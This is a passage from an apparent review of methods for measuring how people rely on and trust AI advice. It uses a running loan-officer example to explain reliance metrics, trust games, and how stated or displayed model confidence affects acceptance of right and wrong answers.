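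Accuracy can also rise without officers getting any better at spotting the model's mistakes. The model is right in most of the disagreements, so anything that makes officers follow it more will improve their results. An officer who switched to the model's answer at random in 50 per cent of disagreements would be right on 75 loans, and one who did so in 70 per cent would be right on 77.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a pattern that fits this account. Adding explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect of explanations on how often participants followed advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice.

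*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that listed the important features, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. A single average of the two fractions would have hidden these opposite effects. Both estimates were imprecise. Plausible values ranged from about 1 per cent or less to 33 per cent for the increase, and from about 1 per cent or less to 25 per cent for the decrease.

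### What agreement alone can show

The concurrent design produces no first decisions, so researchers who use it cannot calculate the two fractions. Schoeffer and colleagues work out what these researchers can learn from the model's accuracy and how often people agree with it. Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 loans, and an officer agrees with it on 87 and overrides it on 13. She is right on 93 loans if all 13 overridden predictions were wrong, and on 67 if all 13 were right. She can be right more often than the model only if she agrees with it on more than 60 loans.

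Their score for the quality of reliance is the officer's position in this range. Officer A's is (81 − 67) / (93 − 67) = 0.54. A score of 0.4 could be better or worse than chance, depending on how often the officer agreed with the model. An officer who agreed with the model on 87 loans chosen at random would average about 0.2, while one who agreed on 50 would average 0.5.

They also show how two changes to a system can look equally good when a report gives only people's accuracy. Suppose people follow half the advice of a 70 per cent accurate model at random, and are right half the time. With one kind of explanation, they follow only 30 per cent of the advice, all of it correct. Another kind raises their agreement to 90 per cent, but they override only correct advice. Their accuracy rises to 60 per cent in both cases, although the second explanation has led them to follow the model almost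 blindly.

### Three views of appropriate reliance

Raees and Papangelis found that researchers classify the same behaviour in three ways. Of the 22 studies, ten used what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, ten used the appropriateness view of Schemmer and colleagues, and two used the dominance view, which Cabitza and colleagues introduced to study how strongly a technology sways its users. The table applies all three to Officer A.

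| First decision | Advice | Final decision | Officer A's loans | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 6 | Over-reliance | Left out | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Appropriate reliance | Left out | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 6 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
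| Wrong | Right | Right | 18 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 7 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 7 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Under-reliance | Left out | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | 56 | Appropriate reliance | Left out | Beneficial reliance |

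Under the traditional view, Officer A relies appropriately on 18 + 7 + 56 = 81 of the 100 loans, which is the same as her accuracy. With only two possible answers, following right advice or rejecting wrong advice always produces a right decision, so the measure adds no information beyond accuracy. The appropriateness view counts only the 38 loans where the advice could have changed her mind.

The dominance view keeps all 100 loans, but it defines "over-reliance" as any switch to the model's answer, even a helpful one. Most readers would therefore mistake the 18 loans that Schemmer and colleagues count as successes for failures. The advantage of this view is that it separates how much the model influenced her from whether that influence helped.

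The choice of participants and systems also limits what these figures show. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, mostly online workers, and about half acknowledged this as a limitation. Seven simulated the AI system instead of building one. People need some knowledge of a task to resist wrong advice. A novice who can only guess whether borrowers will repay does best by always following a model that is 80 per cent accurate, which gives her a relative self-reliance of 0. Her result is a poor guide to what an experienced loan officer would do, since the officer might instead trust her own judgement too much.

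### Following too often and following the wrong advice

Officer A could do better by following the model less often, or by following it just as often but on different loans. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate these two possible improvements in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They start from the switch fraction, which they call the reliance level, and compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who chooses in each case between the person's first decision and the model's advice.

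Suppose the only useful clue in the application files is whether the applicant is self-employed. The 38 disagreements divide like this:

| | Disagreements | Model right | Officer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Salaried applicants** | 22 | 20 | 2 |
| **Self-employed applicants** | 16 | 4 | 12 |

The ideal decision-maker follows the model on salaried applicants and the officer on self-employed ones. She is right on 56 + 20 + 12 = 88 loans, which is the benchmark. The baseline is 80, the number she would get right by always following whichever of the two is more accurate overall. Combining the officer and the model can therefore add at most eight correct decisions.

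The next step is to ask how well the ideal decision-maker could do if she had to follow the model as often as Officer A does, in 25 of the 38 disagreements. She would follow it on all 22 salaried applicants and on three self-employed ones, where it has only a one in four chance of being right. On average she would be right on 86.5 loans. Guo and colleagues define

- reliance loss = (benchmark − best possible at the person's rate) / (benchmark − baseline)
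- discrimination loss = (best possible at the person's rate − actual score) / (benchmark − baseline)

| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| **Share of disagreements in which she follows the model** | 66% | 100% |
| **Right decisions** | 81 | 80 |
| **Best possible at that rate** | 86.5 | 80 |
| **Reliance loss** | 1.5 / 8 = 0.19 | 8 / 8 = 1 |
| **Discrimination loss** | 5.5 / 8 = 0.69 | 0 |

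The ideal rate is 22 out of 38, or 58 per cent, so both officers follow the model too often. This is Officer B's only problem, and she needs to learn that her own judgement is sometimes better. Officer A's rate is nearly right, but she follows the model on the wrong loans. Telling her to trust it less would achieve little, but it could help her a great deal to know that the model does badly on self-employed applicants.

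This changes the meaning of over-reliance. In most studies, an officer over-relies whenever she follows advice that turns out to be wrong. For Guo and colleagues, she over-relies only if she follows the model more often than the ideal decision-maker would. If she follows the model on a salaried applicant who then defaults, she has been unlucky, because the model is right in 20 out of 22 such disagreements. Their definition seems better suited to lending, where even the best advice is sometimes wrong. They also measure losses in payoffs instead of counting errors, so a bank could score decisions in pounds rather than by the number that are right, and give more weight to defaults.

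Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three earlier experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law school admission questions with an AI system's help. Explanations did not improve their results, and Bansal and colleagues suggested that this was because explanations made people over-rely on the system. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the system too often but found that this worsened their results very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following the system on the wrong questions.

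In the second experiment, by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI system was so much better at this that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing by considering the people's opinions. The experiment was therefore a poor test of whether people and AI can do better together.

The third, by Fogliato and colleagues, concerned the risk that a defendant would be rearrested, and compared the two experimental designs. People who gave their own answer first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss than people who saw the prediction at once. The standard procedure may therefore change the behaviour that researchers use it to measure. Results from the two-step design may not apply to a bank whose officers see the model's prediction as soon as they open a file.

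The benchmark is hard to calculate when every case is different. If researchers treat each loan file as unique, the ideal decision-maker in effect knows every outcome in advance and scores 94. If they group similar files, they may miss clues that people use. With the two groups above, for example, the best possible score at Officer C's low rate of following the model would be 79, but she scored 81, so she must have noticed something besides employment status. Guo and colleagues used the first method for their main results and confirmed their conclusions with the second. They acknowledge that the framework does not show whether someone misjudged the model or herself, and that it does not yet cover numerical estimates, where a person can choose a figure between her own and the model's.

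### When ratings and behaviour diverge

Researchers often collect ratings in the same experiments so they can compare what people say with what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of how much they relied on an AI system had a correlation of 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, accounting for about 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour. If both measures follow a bell curve, someone with an above-average rating has about a 64 per cent chance of following the advice more often than average, compared with 50 per cent if the two were unrelated.

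That link is weak, given that the question was about reliance rather than trust. Participants who used the AI's explanations more tended to give higher ratings, while those who used the underlying evidence more tended to give lower ones. A low rating may therefore come from someone who checks the system's work, as employers often want.

Part of the gap is expected, because trust is only one influence on behaviour. A bank should therefore watch officers use its model to find out how they will use it, though it still has to ask them about their attitude to it.

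### A trust game with a chatbot

Economists measure trust through behaviour that does not involve advice. In a trust game, one player receives money and decides how much to send to a second player. The amount sent triples, and the second player decides how much to return.

For *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 2,400 people in six countries chat with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o about everyday topics and then play the game with it. Each person started with 100 points worth real money. Someone who sent the chatbot 60 points kept 40, and the chatbot received 180. The person then finished with 130 points if the chatbot returned 90, or 40 points if it returned nothing. The researchers told participants that how the AI made decisions was unknown and that it aimed to maximise its own points.

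The experiment varied how humanlike the chatbot was in two ways. Its appearance and style were either machinelike or humanlike, with features such as a name, an informal tone and slower replies, and its manner was either factual or warm. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the most humanlike version 0.39 higher for humanlikeness than the least humanlike one, and they sent it more messages. But they entrusted almost the same number of points to both, and the experiment was large enough to rule out all but a small difference.

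Reported trust changed in some countries. The humanlike versions raised it among Brazilian participants, while a humanlike appearance without the warm manner lowered it among Japanese participants. These results are tentative because each version had only about 100 participants per country, but they suggest that a design can change how much people say they trust a chatbot without changing what they are willing to risk on it.

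The game meets several conditions that many trust studies miss, because people have something to lose and can refuse to risk it. However, it tests whether people trust the chatbot to be generous, which is an unusual thing to rely on a system for, rather than whether they trust its answers to be correct. To break even, a participant needs the chatbot to return a third of what it receives. The amount sent may also reflect how much a person likes to gamble. A model that predicts loan defaults has no points to share, so a bank would learn more from the loans its officers risk on the model's advice.

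### Advice with no single correct answer

Most of the measures above require a right answer. When there isn't one, researchers can still observe which advice people choose and how much they are willing to delegate. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to leave a secure job for an art residency. After completing a questionnaire about their values, participants saw three AI advisers' replies to each dilemma and chose the adviser they would want to ask.

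| Adviser | Recommends the option that the person's values favour | Gives reasons based on the person's values | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reasons only** | No | Yes | 40% |
| **Both** | Yes | Yes | 31% |
| **Decision only** | Yes | No | 29% |

Park and colleagues suggest that people may want advisers to show them an alternative, argued from values they share. If so, the agreement fraction would be a poor measure of how useful people find advice, since the most popular adviser was the one that disagreed with them. But participants never said what they would have done themselves, and the researchers inferred it from the questionnaire. Someone who values family more than achievement might still have wanted to take a promotion, so some participants may have chosen the "reasons only" adviser because it recommended what they already preferred.

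The preference faded when participants considered the advisers for new tasks, without seeing what each would say. They could also refuse all three, and did so in 12 per cent of choices about whom to consult, 27 per cent of choices about drafting a message that they could check before sending, and 38 per cent of choices about letting an adviser act for them. The first and last figures come from the same six tasks, such as screening job candidates, so differences between tasks do not explain the increase from 12 to 38 per cent. People whose answers showed a clearer ranking of values were more likely to refuse advice and drafts.

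These choices were hypothetical, but they suggest that a single measure of reliance would miss a distinction that matters to users. For example, a loan officer might be willing to ask a language model for its opinion on a difficult loan but never let it write to the applicant.

### Open-ended output from language models

When a language model writes a summary or a plan, there may be no single piece of advice to accept or reject. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes a user choosing between two options who accepts a model's argument but not its recommendation. It is unclear whether she relied on the model. The agreement fraction would count her as rejecting the advice, although the argument may have shaped her thinking.

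Conversation also makes the two-step procedure harder to use. When an officer asks a language model several questions about an application, its earlier answers may influence her later questions. An opinion recorded before the first question would soon be out of date, and asking for a new one after every reply would interrupt her work. Ibrahim and colleagues note that the few reliance studies that use language models have mostly avoided these problems by asking people to judge whether factual statements are true or false.

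One proposal is to measure how much of the output people keep. One measure is edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another, divided by the length of the text. Suppose a language model writes a 200-word summary of an application that gives the wrong income. One officer changes only the income, for an edit distance of 1 / 200 = 0.005, counted in words. Another rewrites 100 words to improve the style but leaves the income alone, for a distance of about 0.5. By this measure the first officer relied on the model far more, although only the second over-relied on it by accepting the wrong income.

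Researchers can avoid this problem by planting errors. If a bank put one wrong figure in each of 20 summaries, it could count how many remained in the officers' final versions. It would also need to count correct figures that officers changed, or an officer who distrusted everything would look ideal. Planting errors gives researchers a known right answer, but only for the kinds of mistake they thought of.

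Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest judging reliance by its outcome. On their definition, people over-rely if they use a language model and do not achieve what they wanted, and under-rely if they fail without it when it would have helped. This works for tasks with no correct answer, such as asking for career advice, though researchers may have to wait weeks for the result. But good advice can turn out badly, so this definition has the weakness that Guo and colleagues found in older ones. Researchers must also know what would have happened if the person had chosen differently.

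Researchers can avoid that question by recording how people check the output. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend tracking whether users open the sources a model cites and whether they ask follow-up questions. An officer who never opens the application file behind a summary is relying heavily on the language model, even if every summary so far has been accurate. Whether that is a mistake depends on how often the summaries are wrong and how much an error would cost the bank.

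## Experiments that vary a system's quality or show its uncertainty

An officer may follow good advice because the model is good or because its screen looks professional, and her decisions would be the same either way. To tell which reason applies, an evaluator has to vary the model's quality and see whether her trust changes with it.

### A test for warranted trust

Jacovi and colleagues propose a test with three steps:

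1. Measure how much a person trusts the model.
2. Change the model's real quality, for example by damaging it, improving its predictions or replacing it with a model that is always right.
3. Measure the person's trust again.

The more trust changes, the more of it was warranted. The test follows from a causal definition of warranted trust. Sociologists more often judge trust between people by its result, and call it justified if nobody betrayed it. By that standard, a loan officer was justified in trusting a poor model through a lucky year with few defaults. The three-step test would show whether her trust depended on the model's quality.

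Suppose the bank tries two interfaces. The first shows the model's record on recent loans beside each prediction. The second has a polished design and the vendor's logo but no record. Each officer works through 40 past loans with one interface, learns each outcome immediately, and rates their trust from 1 to 7. The officers then do 40 more loans, but for half of them the bank secretly replaces the model, which is right 90 per cent of the time, with one that is right 60 per cent of the time.

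| | First rating | Second rating | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Record shown, worse model** | 5.5 | 3.6 | −1.9 |
| **Record shown, same model** | 5.5 | 5.3 | −0.2 |
| **Polished design, worse model** | 5.6 | 5.2 | −0.4 |
| **Polished design, same model** | 5.6 | 5.3 | −0.3 |

Ratings fell slightly even where the model stayed the same, perhaps because the officers were tired. After the bank subtracts that drop, the worse model lowered trust by 1.7 points with the first interface and by 0.1 with the second, so trust under the polished design barely depended on the model. The first ratings alone would have slightly favoured that design. The three steps do not include a comparison group, but the bank needs one to separate the effect of the model from the effect of tiredness.

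Experiments have found that trust sometimes follows a system's accuracy and sometimes does not. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) used classifiers that were right 3, 76 and 97 per cent of the time, and measured trust by how far people moved their answers away from the truth and towards the classifier's. Every version of a more accurate classifier ranked at least as high as every version of a less accurate one, whether or not its explanations were faithful to the model. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), about 150 people watched an image-detection system whose accuracy rose, fell or stayed level over several rounds. The change in accuracy had no detectable effect on their trust ratings, but being able to correct the system lowered trust.

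### When people cannot notice the change

The second result may have occurred because people's trust did not depend on accuracy, or because they missed the change. Among those who corrected the system, people who saw its accuracy improve were more likely to agree that it was updating correctly than people who saw its accuracy stay the same. Those who saw its accuracy decline did not differ detectably from either group, so some of them may not have noticed the decline.

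Small changes in a model's accuracy are hard to notice. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time makes two mistakes on average over 20 loans. If the bank replaces it with one that is right 85 per cent of the time, about 40 per cent of officers will still see two mistakes or fewer. If the new model is right only 60 per cent of the time, fewer than one officer in 200 will. A test that changes accuracy only slightly can therefore make well-founded trust look unwarranted.

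The bank can check for this by asking officers how many of the last 20 predictions were right. If an officer noticed the extra mistakes but didn't change her rating, her trust probably depends on something other than accuracy. If she didn't notice them, the bank has learned nothing about her from the test.

The test can also misjudge trust that rests on a test report. Suppose an officer trusts the model because the bank's auditors found it accurate on past loans. If the bank secretly damages the model, her trust won't change, although it would have fallen if the auditors had tested the damaged version and shown her the result. Her trust may well be warranted, because the definition requires only that changing the model could in theory change her trust. To find out, the bank would have to rerun the audit as part of the experiment.

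An experiment may also overstate how closely loan officers' trust follows a model's accuracy. If a developer worsens the model by adding random errors, it may refuse an applicant with a large income and no debts. Officers would notice one absurd refusal faster than ten ordinary mistakes, so their trust may fall because of that refusal rather than the lower overall accuracy.

Researchers can also study the link between people and a model by asking people to predict its answers. Jacovi and colleagues accept this as a measure of whether people can anticipate the model, but not as evidence that trust is warranted. The method also tests one case at a time, so it cannot cover a contract about privacy or about how a model treats a whole population.

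### Choosing without seeing the answer

The three-step test includes no method for measuring trust, and people's ratings can differ from their behaviour. Miller collects three protocols that rely mainly on what people do. All three vary the quality of the system or its individual answers, because an explanation should make people more likely to follow good advice and less likely to follow bad advice.

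In the first protocol, each participant tries two systems, one better than the other, with the kind of explanation being tested. Nobody tells them which is better, and the order varies between participants. They then choose which system should do each of several new tasks. Suppose loan officers try one model that is right 90 per cent of the time and another that is right 60 per cent of the time. If they give the better model 16 of 20 new loans with explanations and 12 without, the explanations helped them recognise the better model. Miller takes this design from an experiment by Tobias Huber and colleagues on explaining how software agents act. The experiment tested maps that highlight the inputs an agent relies on, and summaries of the agent's strategy.

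In the second protocol, each participant tries out one system and then chooses, for each task, whether to hand it to the system or do it alone. An officer who is right on 70 loans in 100 should hand them to the better model but not to the worse one. But her choices also depend on how good she thinks she is. If she believes she is right on 95 in 100, she will refuse either model, and the bank may mistake her overconfidence for distrust of the model.

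Aya Hussein and colleagues combined the two designs in a study of people supervising swarms of machines acting together. Each participant worked with both a more and a less reliable system, chose between the system and their own judgement, and filled in a trust questionnaire at intervals. When the same people provide both ratings and choices, researchers can use mediation analysis to estimate how much of a system's effect on choices is due to trust. Suppose a better model raises loan officers' trust ratings by two points and leads them to hand over eight more loans. If each extra point of trust goes with three more loans when the model stays the same, trust accounts for six of the eight and other factors account for two.

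In both protocols, participants choose before they see the system's answer or its explanation. If the officer could see "will repay", she could accept only the answers she already agreed with, and the experiment would measure her agreement with particular answers. When she chooses blind, she has only her view of the model to go on, and she accepts the risk that it is wrong. The idea comes from the exercise in which someone closes their eyes and falls backwards for others to catch, which David Miller and colleagues turned into a game for testing trust in machines. However, officers at work do see the prediction and may be good at spotting a bad one, a skill that a blind choice cannot measure.

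The third protocol uses a single system whose right and wrong answers the researchers know. Philipp Schmidt and Felix Biessmann, who designed it, measured how much information people's answers share with the system's and with the truth. Their trust score is

*T* = information shared with the system / information shared with the truth

A score above 1 is meant to show too much trust, and a score below 1 too little. Suppose half of 100 borrowers defaulted, and all mistakes divide evenly between the two outcomes. If a loan officer agrees with the model on 90 loans and with the true outcome on 80, her decisions share 0.53 bits of information with the model's predictions and 0.28 bits with the true outcomes. Her score is 0.53/0.28, or about 1.9, which is consistent with following the model too closely.

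But the score can mislead. An officer who gets every loan right shares 1 bit with the truth. If the model is right on 80 of 100 loans, she shares 0.28 bits with it. Her score is then 0.28, which suggests serious distrust, although she differs from the model only where it is wrong. Shared information also doesn't distinguish agreement from contradiction, so an officer who contradicted the model on 90 loans would share as much with it as one who agreed on 90. Miller himself objects that the score measures agreement, not reliance. He suggests hiding the system's answer and explanation here as well, and letting people choose between the system and themselves.

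### Stated and observed accuracy

Researchers can also leave a system as it is and change what people hear about it. In an early experiment by Ming Yin and colleagues (2019), people reported more trust in a system when the researchers claimed a higher accuracy for it. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) adds that this effect shrank once people experienced a lower accuracy in practice. People's initial trust was therefore partly unwarranted, because it came from a claim, but it moved towards the evidence as they gained experience with the system.

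A stated accuracy can raise trust even when it gives no reason for trust. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) describes a fake-review experiment by Lai and Tan in which people followed the model more when told its accuracy, whether the stated figure was the true 87 per cent or only 50 per cent. Explaining the percentage as a frequency almost removed the effect, which suggests that some people had taken any figure as a sign of quality. The effect is not reliable, since a later study of deceptive text, *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), found no significant rise in trust from an accuracy statement shown with guidelines.

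When people have both claims about a model and experience of using it, experience seems to count for more. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) summarises an experiment by Amy Rechkemmer and Ming Yin in which a model's stated confidence changed what people believed about its answers, but the accuracy they observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted them. This is encouraging for a bank whose loan officers can see outcomes quickly, but officers who must wait years have little except claims to go on.

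Technical training does not prevent unwarranted trust. Jacovi and colleagues cite an experiment by Harmanpreet Kaur and others in which data scientists came to trust models without good reason, even though they understood some of the mathematics. *A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI* (2023) describes what appears to be the same research and reports that many of the data scientists took the charts from popular explanation tools at face value. They seem to have trusted the tools more because the tools were widely used. The review also warns that developers who have spent a long time on a model may accept an explanation because it fits what they already believe. Both problems could affect the answer when a bank asks its own developers whether a model deserves trust.

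### Showing the model's confidence

An accuracy figure is the same for every applicant, whereas confidence varies from one prediction to the next.

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) tested this with 72 online workers, who predicted from eight facts, such as age and occupation, whether someone in US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice cases, each participant made 40 predictions, and after each one chose between their own answer and the model's. They earned 5 cents for a right final answer and lost 2 cents for a wrong one. Half of the participants saw the model's confidence, which was well calibrated, in the form "correct 9 times out of 10 on individuals similar to this one". To get enough doubtful cases, the researchers drew equal numbers from five levels of confidence between 50 and 100 per cent.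 On these cases the model was right 75 per cent of the time and people alone 65 per cent.

Participants who saw the model's confidence chose its answer more often when the confidence was above 80 per cent, but below that there was little difference. Participants who did not see the confidence chose the model's answer about equally often at every level. Because the confidence was accurate, showing it led people to rely more on the answers that were more likely to be right, but it did not make their final answers more accurate.

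The effect on reliance was much the same when people decided whether to hand a case over to the model without seeing its answer. With only nine people in each of its eight versions, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. In a follow-up, nine more people saw a chart of how each fact had raised or lowered the prediction, instead of the model's confidence. They relied on the model about equally at every level of confidence, as did people who had seen nothing extra, but this group was too small to settle whether such charts help.

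The way a system shows uncertainty can also lead people to reject good advice. Bhatt and colleagues imagine a model that estimates the stage of a patient's breast cancer and gives a range that should contain the true stage 95 per cent of the time. For many healthy patients, the range would include early cancer. Doctors might find the model too vague to use and always overrule it, although a narrower range with a lower chance of containing the true stage could have helped them.

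### When the person and the model fail on the same cases

Zhang and colleagues suspect that participants found the same cases hard as the model did, and that this is why their final answers did not improve. Suppose a well-calibrated model gives a confidence of 0.9 for 100 loans and 0.6 for another 100. Working alone, two officers are each right on 135 of the 200 loans.

| | Model right | First officer right | Second officer right |
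|---|---|---|---|
| **100 loans at 0.9 confidence** | 90 | 80 | 55 |
| **100 loans at 0.6 confidence** | 60 | 55 | 80 |
| **Follow the model only at 0.9** | | 90 + 55 = 145 | 90 + 80 = 170 |

Both officers use the model's confidence sensibly, following the model where its confidence is high and deciding for themselves where it is low. The second officer gains a great deal because she does best on the cases where the model is weak. The first does better than she would alone, but worse than the 150 she would get by always following the model. She was right to trust the doubtful predictions less, but her own judgement on those cases was no better.

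Zhang and colleagues' participants resembled the first officer. On average they were less accurate than the model at every level of its confidence, though the gap was smaller when the model was less confident. When it was most confident, they usually agreed with it already, so following it more often changed few answers. The researchers had tried to give some participants an advantage by withholding marital status, the most important fact, from the model and telling those participants that they had done so. But this lowered the model's accuracy in ordinary testing only from 84 to 83 per cent, so knowing marital status gave people little useful information that the model lacked.

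Before paying for a confidence display, a bank can compare its loan officers' accuracy with the model's at each level of model confidence. If the officers are no more accurate than the model in cases where its confidence is low, they need new information, such as a payslip or a phone call to the applicant. The display could still help them choose which applicants to call.

### Learning to correct a misleading confidence

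Zhang and colleagues used a well-calibrated model, but many language models are not well calibrated. Moore (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that current ones are still overconfident on average. People could compensate if they learned that when a particular model gives 90 per cent confidence, its answers are correct only 70 per cent of the time.

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can learn to use an AI system's stated confidence to judge when it is right. In each of 50 trials, their 200 participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, saw the system's claim about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that claim, and judged whether the system was right. They then learned whether they had judged correctly. The numbers of dots were equal and the system was right half the time, so its confidence was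 the only useful clue. Different groups saw confidence that was ordinary, too high, too low or reversed, meaning that the system was more often right when it was less sure.

| Confidence | Correct in first ten trials | Correct in last ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary** | 62% | 86% |
| **Too high** | 55% | 87% |
| **Too low** | 62% | 88% |
| **Reversed** | 42% | 69% |

Participants in this study got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The group shown inflated confidence accepted 62 per cent of the wrong answers at first but only 19 per cent by the end, when they accepted 92 per cent of the right ones. The group shown reversed confidence had much more difficulty. Over the last 20 trials, 44 per cent of its participants were still right no more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with under 15 per cent of participants in the other three groups.

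Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula that turns the system's confidence *c* into a person's belief *v* that it is right:

ln(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × ln(*c* / (1 − *c*))

Here *b* is the person's general trust in the system and *w* is how strongly they respond to its confidence. On average, people began with *b* = 0.60 and *w* = 0.69. When the system reported 50 per cent confidence, they believed it had a 65 per cent chance of being right, and when it reported 90 per cent, they believed it had an 89 per cent chance. After each trial, both numbers change in proportion to the person's surprise. If the system is wrong at 90 per cent confidence and the person's learning rate is 0.18, *b* falls from 0.60 to 0.44 and *w* from 0.69 to 0.34. The person's belief in the next answer given with 90 per cent confidence then falls from 89 to 76 per cent. The people who never mastered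 reversed confidence ended with *w* close to zero, which means they had stopped paying attention to the confidence instead of learning to read it backwards.

The participants had an easier task than a bank's officers would. The confidence figures separated right answers from wrong ones well enough for an ideal judge to reach 97 per cent, and participants got feedback immediately. The error in the confidence figures also stayed constant, whereas Moore found that language models are most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest. A user who learned to subtract 20 points from every figure would therefore underestimate such a model on the easiest tasks.

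### Confidence in words

When a chatbot expresses its confidence in words, small changes in wording can affect how often people rely on its answers. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 4 per cent of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 88 per cent of the time when it began with "I'm sure it's". The rate was 52 per cent for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84 per cent for "I'm pretty confident it's", although those two phrases seem to mean nearly the same thing.

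Rathi and colleagues compared how much people relied on a model in different languages. They recruited 45 bilingual speakers of English and French, 45 of English and German, and 45 of English and Japanese. Participants saw hard geography questions with only the opening words of a model's answer, and chose whether to rely on the model or look the answer up. They relied on strongly confident openings 55 per cent of the time in French, 62 per cent in German, 66 per cent in English and 79 per cent in Japanese. Japanese speakers also relied more on hedged openings in Japanese than in English, perhaps because hedging is ordinary politeness in Japanese and so is a weaker sign of doubt.

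The researchers then multiplied each reliance rate by how often GPT-4o was wrong when it sounded certain. The result, which they call the overreliance risk, was 7.5 per cent in English and 11.7 per cent in Japanese. This estimates how often people would accept a wrong answer that sounded certain. It does not test whether they can recognise a wrong answer, because participants never saw a full answer and could only respond to the tone. The error rates also came from exam questions, while the reliance rates came from geography questions, where people may know less and rely on the model more.

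*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* compared language models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence in those answers after reading the models' usual explanations. People's confidence had a much higher calibration error, across different models and for both multiple-choice and short-answer questions. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated the models' accuracy. The models' confidence contained some information about their mistakes that their explanations did not convey.

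A system can show uncertainty by hedging its answers. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) compared confident answers from a language model with answers that began with phrases such as "I'm not sure". Hedging lowered people's confidence in the system and made them accept its answers less often. Poelitz and colleagues cite the study as finding that hedging did not improve accuracy, but the original paper's abstract reports that participants' accuracy rose. Higher accuracy would not prove that people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, because if a system's answers are worse than people's own, trusting all of them less also raises accuracy.

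### Whether a warning falls on the right answers

A warning can help people tell right answers from wrong ones only if it appears more often on the wrong ones. Two recent experiments show how much this matters.

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed each of 5,151 US adults one screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about a house plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some people also saw sources, or a sign of high or low confidence, shown as a label, a speech bubble, a percentage or a phrase alongside sources. Both right and wrong answers appeared with high and low confidence.

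On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of answers shown with high confidence at 3.77 and those shown with low confidence at 3.62. The gap between right answers (3.77) and wrong answers (3.62) was almost the same. High confidence raised ratings about equally for right and wrong answers, so people relied a little more on both. Using the displayed confidence could not have helped them judge better, because it was unrelated to whether the answer was right. If high confidence had appeared only on right answers and low confidence only on wrong ones, the combined gap would probably have been about 0.3 points. That is still small, and low-confidence answers were rated above the middle of the scale even though one version of the display gave a confidence of 30 per cent.

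After the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, correctness had a very large effect on trust, while the type of indicator no longer had a detectable effect. Trust in wrong answers fell by 1.4 points on average. Warren and colleagues report that trust in the chatbot fell most when a wrong answer was shown with high confidence, and they suggest that designers err on the side of caution.

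Interviews with eight chatbot users suggest one reason for the weak effect. Some took a confidence figure as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was right or as how closely the answer matched a source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked its work. Several changed their interpretation during the interview. An officer who thinks "85 per cent" means that the system has already checked its work will check less than one who expects 15 mistakes in 100.

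Poelitz and colleagues varied where the warnings appeared. Their 210 participants judged recorded moves from a puzzle game. In the game, a person describes a piece, and an AI system, usually out of sight, picks one and places it. The system picked the right piece in about 36 per cent of the recorded moves. Each participant saw one version of the system's messages and said whether they would accept each move or do something else, such as undo it or ask a question. The last column, calculated from the acceptance rates, is how often people would have responded correctly, by accepting a right move or not accepting a wrong one.

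| What people saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original message** | 79% | 78% | 42% |
| **Description of the piece added** | 79% | 57% | 56% |
| **Description, with hedges only on wrong moves** | 74% | 36% | 67% |
| **Description, with hedges where the model was unsure** | 60% | 50% | 54% |
| **Original message and a view of the board** | 65% | 30% | 68% |

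With the original messages, people could not tell right moves from wrong ones at all. A plain description of the chosen piece helped, because people could compare it with the piece they wanted. Hedges on wrong moves helped further and did about as much good as seeing the board. But the researchers used the correct answers to place hedges on about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones, which no working system could do.

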